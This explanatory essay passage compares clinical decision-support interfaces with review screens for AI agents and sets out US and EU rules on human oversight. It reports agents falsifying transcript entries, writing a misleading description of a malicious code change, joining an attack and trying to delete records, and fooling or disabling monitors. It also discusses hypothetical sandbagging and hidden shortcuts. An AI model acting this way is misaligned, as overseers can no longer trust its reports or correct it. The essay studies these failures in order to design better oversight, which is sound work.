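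A safety reviewer's screen should therefore link each statement in an AI-written summary to the part of the transcript that supports it, and present the summary as a list of places to look. The investigators tried to check their analysts against the original messages, but often found the messages hard to understand without a lot of context. Links alone won't be enough if the linked passages take too long to interpret.

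Clinicians seldom have to ask whether part of an X-ray is missing, but a safety reviewer's records may be incomplete, so the reviewer's screen should state how much of the activity it covers. The investigators checked whether their own records were complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had sent each one. From this sample, they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the messages. This check could become a standard feature of review interfaces.

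The investigators couldn't intervene, because the attack was over. They also depended on OpenAI, the company under review, for access, and it could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models. They stand by their conclusions but acknowledge that some drafting decisions reflected a concern that companies might stop inviting outside investigators. Physicians have conflicts of interest too, but the evidence they use isn't normally controlled by someone who might prefer a milder diagnosis.

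### When an agent misreports its work

Safety reviewers and clinicians differ most in who produces the evidence they rely on. A clinical risk model can be badly wrong, but the blood test shown beside its score comes independently from a laboratory. Patients sometimes give their doctors false or incomplete accounts, but doctors can examine them or order a test. An agent, however, produces both the work and much of the record that a reviewer would use to check it. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them, or to appear to have finished.

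Wijk and colleagues estimate that agents deliberately falsified entries in more than 7% of the study's transcripts. All the examples they found were small trials and easy to spot, but a reviewer who knows agents do this can no longer trust a transcript the way a radiologist trusts a scan. AISI also uses transcripts to check whether a model misreports its progress or leaves out important information. Different kinds of misreporting affect different displays.

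The agent that proposed the malicious change to private code also wrote the description that made it look harmless. A screen that showed only the agent's description would pass the deception on to the reviewer, so it should also show the changed lines or the command. Some of the graders wanted to be able to question the agent, but its answers may also be false. One developer in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* estimated that an agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time, and found it so confident that the errors were hard to notice. If a reviewer asks an agent whether it switched off a monitor, the answer may help her find the right part of the log, but she can't rely on it as proof. The screen should get the monitor's status from a separate system that the agent can't change, and should raise an alarm if there is a gap in the record.

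An agent could also do worse work than it is capable of and blame an obstacle that doesn't exist. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging, and AISI has evaluated ten methods of detecting it.

Sandbagging would undermine displays that otherwise look promising. A list of what an agent couldn't find and which tests it hadn't run helps a reviewer only if the agent reports honestly, and she could mistake an invented obstacle for candour. With only one run to review, she could try the blocked step herself, but she would need a reason to suspect it. The pattern would become visible only across many matched tasks. If an agent completed 60% of one kind of task but only 50% of another, equally difficult kind, a company would need about 390 independent tasks of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A test programme would have to collect this evidence, and the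 reviewer's screen should show its results for the kind of task she is reviewing.

A transcript may become less reliable when an agent expects to be judged by it. The agents in the Hugging Face incident wrongly believed that the test's scoring software would read their transcripts to see how they had reached their answers, and many looked for ways to falsify or delete parts of the record. An agent could also take a shortcut without mentioning it. A dashboard that counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning could then show an improvement that hadn't happened. To measure the behaviour, the dashboard has to look for shortcuts in the agent's actions and finished work.

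A reviewer's decisions could encourage such omissions. If she rejects a run because of something the agent wrote in its reasoning, and the developer trains on that rejection, the next version may write less about it without behaving any better. Even an attentive reviewer could therefore teach agents to hide faults, a risk that Mitchell and colleagues attributed to approvals by tired reviewers. To reduce this risk, a review screen could record problems in the work separately from troubling statements in the reasoning, and send only the former to the people who train the model.

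The agent's reasoning is still useful evidence. In the Hugging Face attack, agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway, which gave investigators some of their clearest evidence. METR also thinks monitoring AI reasoning probably works, because the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks. It found that companies' monitoring systems had caught many harmful actions, although their quality varied and agents could sometimes fool or disable them. A troubling statement is therefore good reason to investigate, but a clean transcript is much weaker evidence that nothing went wrong. Doctors use some tests this way, acting on a positive result but not relying on a negative one.

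The falsified transcripts and the misleading description are documented, while the invented obstacle and the unmentioned shortcut are hypothetical. The Hugging Face investigation did not measure how often such records mislead human reviewers or which display would help them most, so the changes suggested here are based only on how each display gets its information.

### What the law requires of the interface

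US and EU rules both address whether a person can check an AI system, but they apply the requirement to different products. The FDA's 2026 guidance explains when clinical decision support is exempt from device regulation. Among other conditions, the clinician must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software. A product that fails this condition isn't banned, but the FDA may regulate it as a device.

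For a designer, this requirement is largely about what the clinician can see and understand. A treatment recommendation without reasons would not meet it. Urgency also matters, because a clinician who has to act within seconds may have no time for an independent review, however good the explanation is.

The rule doesn't cover coding agents or safety reviewers, but its wording suggests a useful test for their screens: whether they let the reviewer check more than the agent's own account. A review based only on that account is hardly independent. The programmer who checks the billing repair can meet the test by opening the changed files and running them, but not by reading only the agent's summary.

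Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, a category that includes some systems used in education and employment as well as many medical devices. It could apply to an AI that grades students, for instance. Developers have to design such a system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
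- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

The US condition concerns the basis for a recommendation, since a clinician already controls the treatment. Article 14 also requires controls over the system, so it fits agents better. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* predicts that Article 14's requirements will conflict with developers' shortcuts, such as accepting code because it passed its tests. But most agents that write code or process refunds probably don't count as high-risk under the Act. The Act also exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, which may cover much of a safety reviewer's work at an AI developer.

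The EU AI Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk uses, and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A company planning a review screen for the EU market should confirm the date for its type of product.

Neither set of rules specifies how many errors a reviewer has to catch. A screen could show reasons, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, and its users might still approve most of the dangerous commands they see, as the testers of Claude Code did. Measuring how many they stop would require a test with planted errors.
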